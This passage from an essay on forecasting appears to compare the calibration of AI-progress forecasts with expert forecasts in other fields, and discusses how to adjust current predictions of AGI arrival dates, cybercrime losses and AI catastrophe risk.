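McKenzie and colleagues tested whether knowing more about a subject makes people less overconfident. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told everyone to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss. Both groups were about equally overconfident on both halves. The experts' ranges were centred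 closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

These were factual questions, but forecasts show similar errors. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, in April 2020 for 75% ranges on four outcomes of the COVID-19 pandemic by the end of that year. Of the experts' 402 ranges, 175 (44%) contained the outcome. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK, and there were about 75,000. The general public did much worse, with each person's ranges containing an average of about 0.5 of the four outcomes. The pandemic affected every question at once, as a leap in AI would, so the experts' 402 ranges are evidence about one event.

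By these standards, AI forecasters don't look unusually overconfident. Individual respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave 80% ranges that held 77% of the time, far better than the students, the professionals or the pandemic experts, although only a minority gave ranges at all. Hypermind's ranges held in three cases out of six, which resembles the usual laboratory result, but those were aggregate ranges, and most of the experiments measured individuals. Prieto found that forecasters in an earlier, smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus members and AI safety experts, were somewhat too cautious on 23 yes-or-no questions, though the result was also consistent with good calibration.

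*The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives a milder interpretation of the experiments. People may prefer a narrow, informative range to a wide one that is sure to be right, and most studies give them no clear reason to do otherwise. Rewarding overall coverage doesn't solve this, because someone who wants nine hits out of ten can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong. The essay expresses doubt that anyone has found a good incentive. The interval score is a candidate because it penalizes both width and misses, and LEAP's scoring works in much the same way. If people scored this way still give ranges that are too narrow, a preference for informative answers is a weaker explanation.

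Overconfidence also can't explain the direction of the errors. If the ranges were only too narrow, outcomes should have fallen both above and below them. On language and mathematics benchmarks, progress was faster than the range allowed in every miss, so those forecasts must have been too low as well as too narrow.

### The same test on energy costs

Energy cost forecasts offer a comparison from outside AI, since they also involve experts giving ranges for a fast-moving technology. In 2015 researchers asked wind-power experts for a median cost and a low-cost case that had only a 10% chance of proving too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2014 and 2019 the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36% and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%, depending on the estimate. Both fell further than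 in the median expert's low-cost case. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes virtually all forecasts from around 2015 as wrong.

Cheap loans and steel explain only a little of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues think that new auctions pushed prices down and that turbines grew faster than experts expected. Less than a third of the way to 2030, turbines had already grown by nearly half the amount forecast for that year. Extending the historical trend would have done no better for onshore wind, because its cost fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of installed capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. The experts who forecast best were more optimistic than the others and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost cases.

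Forecasts for other energy technologies had similar problems. Meng, Way and colleagues, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), checked forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The 90% ranges from statistical models that extended past trends contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But even the models' medians were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The researchers warn that the technologies were related and the period was short, and the AI record has the same weaknesses.

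Experts may do better when the questions are closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customisation it needs, and a model turns those ratings into cost projections. For three established technologies, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

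AI experts are therefore not unusual in having given ranges that were too narrow and central guesses that were too slow. The energy results also weaken the idea that forecasters overestimate physical technology, since they were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture but not hopeful enough about wind. One difference is that wind power was already a large industry in 2015, while commercial plants for capturing carbon from the air had barely begun. A forecast for an industry that hardly exists depends heavily on whether announced projects get built.

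### Few outcomes, selected questions and informed judges

The questions are strongly dependent on one another, so they provide very little evidence. Improvements in language models around 2022 and 2023 account for all three of Hypermind's misses. Better mathematical reasoning in 2025 and 2026 accounts for most of the later misses, and AI companies' willingness to spend accounts for the miss on training cost. If these count as three independent errors, all three would fall in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The record is therefore consistent with a general tendency to underestimate AI, but it is too small to establish one, and certainly too small to give a reliable coverage rate.

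People do write forecasting questions about benchmarks whose scores are already rising, but this objection matters less than it seems to. Forecasters who know about the rise can take it into account, so their medians should still be too high as often as too low. Popularity might speed up progress, because labs work hard on the tests that people watch. Yet SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first in its model announcements, was the only benchmark in the AI 2025 survey whose score fell short of the median forecast.

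Selecting cases after the event does far more damage. A Millennium problem solved in 2026 attracts attention, while the many things that forecasters correctly expected not to happen are easily forgotten. An event forecast for a distant date can also surprise us now by coming early, but not yet by coming late. The 12 fixed-date benchmark scores are therefore better evidence than a longer list of famous surprises. The choice of questions can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. The 2022 tournament included many questions about rare events, which favored the rule of predicting no change.

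Judges who know both the forecast and the result may also lean towards one verdict. Benchmark scores leave little room for this, but the 2016 tasks leave a lot. Levermore's range for the number done by 2023 was 7 to 15. The researchers had expected about 9, so they were slightly too hopeful if the true number was 7 and much too cautious if it was 15. Removing this doubt would require someone who hasn't seen the forecasts to judge the tasks, using criteria written before the results were in.

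## What this changes for forecasts of AI risk

None of the outcomes so far was a catastrophe, so they can't directly test anyone's estimate of how likely one is. But estimates of risk depend on dates, quantities and assumptions about the pace of AI progress, and forecasters have at times misjudged all of these.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey of its expert panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table shows the survey's main results alongside forecasts from the 2022 tournament, LEAP's previous survey and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

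| Event | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% |
| The same event | LEAP superforecasters | 70% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress is slow | LEAP experts | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | LEAP experts | 10% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 2022 experts | 3% |
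| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | LEAP experts | Median 2050, 50% range 2039 to 2065 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 | AI Futures Project | 35% to 65% |

The 62% and the 10% are forecasts of very different events. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million, by the end of it. The harm event has a threshold of 50 deaths, which a single accident could meet. Forecasters thought its most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

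The AGI dates in the table assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely this was, and the median expert gave it an 80% chance. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Multiplying the 80% by the conditional probability for each date gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the chance at 50% in about 2057.

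The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, though many others remain sceptical.

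### Why a single probability has no coverage

A forecast of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 can't be scored by whether it contained the outcome. Both "10%" and "2% to 10%" give probabilities, while the outcome will be a yes or a no. If the century passes safely, someone who said 2% deserves slightly more credit than someone who said 10%, by a ratio of 0.98 to 0.90. It would take 27 independent tests of this kind, all without a catastrophe, to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

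Disagreement among experts can't replace the missing range. When LEAP's experts were asked whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. The outcome will count as either 0% or 100%, and both lie outside that spread. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands in their charts, which show how far experts' central guesses differ, "are not confidence intervals". The AI Futures Project's "35% to 65%" also appears to describe differences between its authors.

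AI models also disagree in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard with forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, using the same 10% death threshold, ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were trained on much of the same text, so they could easily agree more closely than this and still all be wrong.

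Agreement among experts can also come from the survey method. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, receive feedback and answer again. The feedback can introduce people to better arguments, but if their answers converge, they still haven't observed any more outcomes than when they started.

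### Widening a range

Dates and quantities do have coverage, so past misses can suggest how much wider to make their ranges. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that holds 90% of outcomes extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, and one that holds 50% extends 0.674. Hypermind's forecasters gave 90% ranges, but only three of six held. To hold 90% of outcomes, their ranges would have needed to be wider by a factor of

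$$
k=\frac{1.645}{0.674}\approx 2.4 .
$$

In the AI 2025 survey, by contrast, individual 80% ranges held 77% of the time, which gives a factor of only about 1.06.

LEAP's forecast of cybercrime shows what these factors do. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Losses tend to grow by multiples, so it makes sense to widen the ratio between the two figures, 93/70 = 1.33, by raising it to the power $k$:

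$$
70\times 1.33^{2.4}\approx 140,\qquad 70\times 1.33^{1.06}\approx 95 .
$$

The upper quartile becomes $140 billion if LEAP's experts are as overconfident as Hypermind's forecasters were, but only $95 billion if they are like the respondents to the AI 2025 survey. The larger figure is probably too high, since it relies on three related misses on language benchmarks and a website that limited how wide ranges could be. The smaller one comes from one-year forecasts, while this forecast covers five years. A figure between the two seems reasonable, though we can't determine it precisely from the record.

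Widening a forecast's range doesn't move its median, and here the median may be too low. Reported cybercrime losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is above the median forecast even for rapid AI progress. The median expert expected losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, just as LEAP's experts expected slower gains on FrontierMath.

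The ranges from the AI Futures Project's model were too narrow as well. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, so a 90% range from the model would have missed it. But the 1.7 figure is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. In that case the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.2 times, which would have been far less surprising given the model's forecast.

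### Shifting a range

When nearly all the misses fall on one side of the forecast ranges, widening the ranges in both directions wastes much of the added width on the other side. Forecasters can instead shift the whole forecast toward the side where the misses fell.

In summer 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% at the end of 2030, more than five years away. AI had passed that score by September 2026, in less than a quarter of the expected time. If the panel has misjudged AGI to the same degree, its waits should be four times shorter:

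| Point in the AGI forecast | Original wait from 2026 | Original date | Quarter of the wait | Shifted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 years | 2039 | 3 years | 2029 |
| 50% | 24 years | 2050 | 6 years | 2032 |
| 75% | 39 years | 2065 | 10 years | 2036 |

This is a very large change to base on one benchmark. The panel expected the share of working hours in which people use AI to rise by 2 percentage points, and the corrected figures suggest 1.6. Applying that error would lengthen the wait by a quarter and move the median to 2056. AGI as LEAP defined it resembles both measures, since a system would need to solve hard problems and do ordinary jobs. People who consider benchmarks a poor guide to ordinary jobs have reason to shift the date less. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

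Adjusting the experts' AGI dates for past forecasting errors could also correct the same error twice, because they gave those dates in spring 2026, after seeing much of the surprising progress. After the first miss on MATH, Metaculus members raised their forecast for 2023, which turned out slightly too high.

The dates may not respond to evidence in a way that a fixed correction could repair. LEAP's median is 24 years away, as the AI Impacts median was in 2023. The definitions and respondents differ, so this may be a coincidence. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether researchers have updated their dates or are continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. If it is a habit, the size of a past benchmark error is little help in deciding how far to move the date.

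### Changing the weights on slow and rapid progress

An event with no coverage can still depend on something that people can forecast and check. In LEAP's slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. If these were the only possibilities, and $w$ were the chance of rapid progress, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be

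$$
10\%\times w+2\%\times(1-w).
$$

LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario 23% in 2025, though that figure seems to mix probabilities with guesses about a vote. Someone persuaded by the record of forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress might raise it to 60%.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | 23% weight on rapid | 60% weight on rapid | Experts' overall forecast |
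|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 5% |

With the 23% weight, the sum nearly reproduces the experts' overall forecasts for 2030 and 2050, but it is too low for 2100. One reason may be that it leaves out moderate progress. The experts gave 28% to the slow scenario, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. For all three to average 5%, moderate progress would need to carry a risk of about 4.4%. Raising rapid progress to 60% and shrinking the other two in proportion would then give 7.4%. (This is approximate, because group medians need not average in this way and the weights are a year older than the risk estimates.)

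Moving from 23% to 60% also needs a justification. It multiplies the odds by five, so the evidence would have to be five times as likely if progress is heading for the rapid scenario as if it isn't. The results in mathematics alone probably aren't such strong evidence. We would also see them in a world with brilliant AI mathematicians and clumsy robots, which would fall short of the rapid scenario.

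Changing the weights on the two scenarios can't settle most of the disagreement about risk either. Being certain of rapid progress would raise the two-scenario estimate only from 3.8% to 10%, a factor of 2.6, whereas in 2022 the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, but even then it could be little more than half the experts' figure. The two groups seem to disagree about what advanced AI would do as well as when it will arrive.

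The gap between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure how much a policy of slowing AI would reduce the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) uses an election to explain the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a Democratic win would predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely if governments regulate little and countries are racing each other. Some of the extra risk would then come from those conditions, and slowing AI would not remove that part.

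Anyone who raises their estimate of catastrophe by giving more weight to rapid progress should also raise their estimate of the benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Moving the weight on rapid progress from 23% to 60% lowers the expected number of deaths from about 1.39 million to 0.96 million.

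### Trust by type of question

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. This suggests that a reader can learn more by matching each risk forecast to the most similar past questions than by choosing one group to believe.

| Current forecast | Most similar past questions | How the forecasts did | Reasonable adjustment |
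|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Benchmarks and mathematics; use of AI at work | Too slow on the first, about right on the second | Somewhat earlier and wider |
| Cybercrime losses | AI companies' revenue | Too low | Wider, especially upwards |
| Government restrictions | Public concern, propaganda, Chinese nationalisation of AI | More expected than happened | Wider, with no clear shift |
| AI catastrophe | None | No record | None from coverage alone |

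Accuracy on ordinary questions gives little reason to prefer AI models' estimates of catastrophic AI risk to experts' estimates, whether or not AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. The models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12.3%, compared with the experts' 5%. The institute points to AI's success on ForecastBench as a reason to take such forecasts seriously. But Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly, a subject where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think the anomaly is real.

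### Whether skill on capabilities carries over to harm

A forecast can be right about AI's capabilities but wrong about how people will respond to them. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, through factors such as the public's reaction to a serious accident and whether the United States and China negotiate. Nardo also notes that the AI Futures Project's models take the political response as given.

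That response strongly affects the 10% figure. Some LEAP forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not expect this. Benchmark results don't help resolve that disagreement. They also don't help assess the median expert's forecast that, if AI progress is rapid, there is about a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

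The few past forecasts about AI's effects on society don't support simply raising forecasts of AI risk. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected more propaganda than there turned out to be, and respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected more public concern than there was. But OpenAI's models reached all three of the higher danger levels the same survey asked about, including one that the median respondent gave only a 30% chance. Forecasters may have underestimated AI's capabilities while expecting its effects on society too soon.

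One argument still supports raising estimates of risk, though it doesn't show by how much. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. If their AGI dates are too late, they have probably overestimated that time. Forecasters' short-run accuracy doesn't help to decide the size of the increase, since in the 2022 tournament it had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk.

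Demanding better coverage can also backfire, because forecasters can achieve it by giving very wide ranges. LEAP's scoring discourages this by penalizing unneeded width, but someone who says only that AGI will come "between 2027 and 2100" faces no such penalty.

### Risk forecasts that come due soon

Several current forecasts will face a test within five years.

| Question | Forecast | When the answer comes |
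|---|---|---|
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid | 2027 |
| First US, UK or EU restriction on an AI model's initial public release, on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | When it happens |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | End of 2027 |
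| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | About 15% by 2031 | 2031 |

The cybercrime figure will come first, but it may not distinguish between the two scenarios. If reported losses grow for another year at their average rate since 2022, the total would be about $27 billion, which is between the two medians. The scenarios also describe AI in 2030, so nobody will know in 2027 which median should have applied. A total near $21 billion or above $40 billion would be more informative, although a change in how many victims report their losses could produce either.

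The AI Futures Project's forecast will be a much sharper test. LEAP's AGI dates imply about a 3% chance of AGI before 2028, assuming a constant yearly chance until 2039. If AGI arrives before 2028, the result would favour a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 3% by about 17 to one. If it doesn't, the result would favour the lower forecast by only about two to one. The milestones differ, because the AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, while LEAP requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of its panel. A deliberate slowdown would also make the result harder to interpret.

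The harm forecast combines the median expert's 62% by 2050 with a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. The panel that Saeri and colleagues questioned seems far more worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a figure of one in five for AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm. Catastrophe here means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Only the last could qualify without also meeting LEAP's thresholds, so the next five years can test the disagreement between the two panels.

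The forecast about government restrictions nearly resolved two days after the survey closed, when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released the models. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American firms, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reports in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the permission came on the same day as the limited release of a new OpenAI model.

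The OpenAI release is harder to score because the result depends on what counts as a restriction. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners at first, and that OpenAI agreed. If a request that a company accepts counts, the event came about two weeks after the survey, and a constant yearly chance would have given an event that soon a probability of less than 1%. If only a formal order counts, the question is still open and the forecast has not missed. The institute said it would check whether the government's actions met its criteria.

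Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events would build a track record faster. The institute's AI dashboard includes forecasts of harm from cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI at several levels of severity, and the shortest of its catastrophe forecasts cover the next six months. A long series of forecasts about minor incidents could show whether the models' probabilities are accurate at that scale, though that accuracy might not extend to an event that kills hundreds of millions of people.
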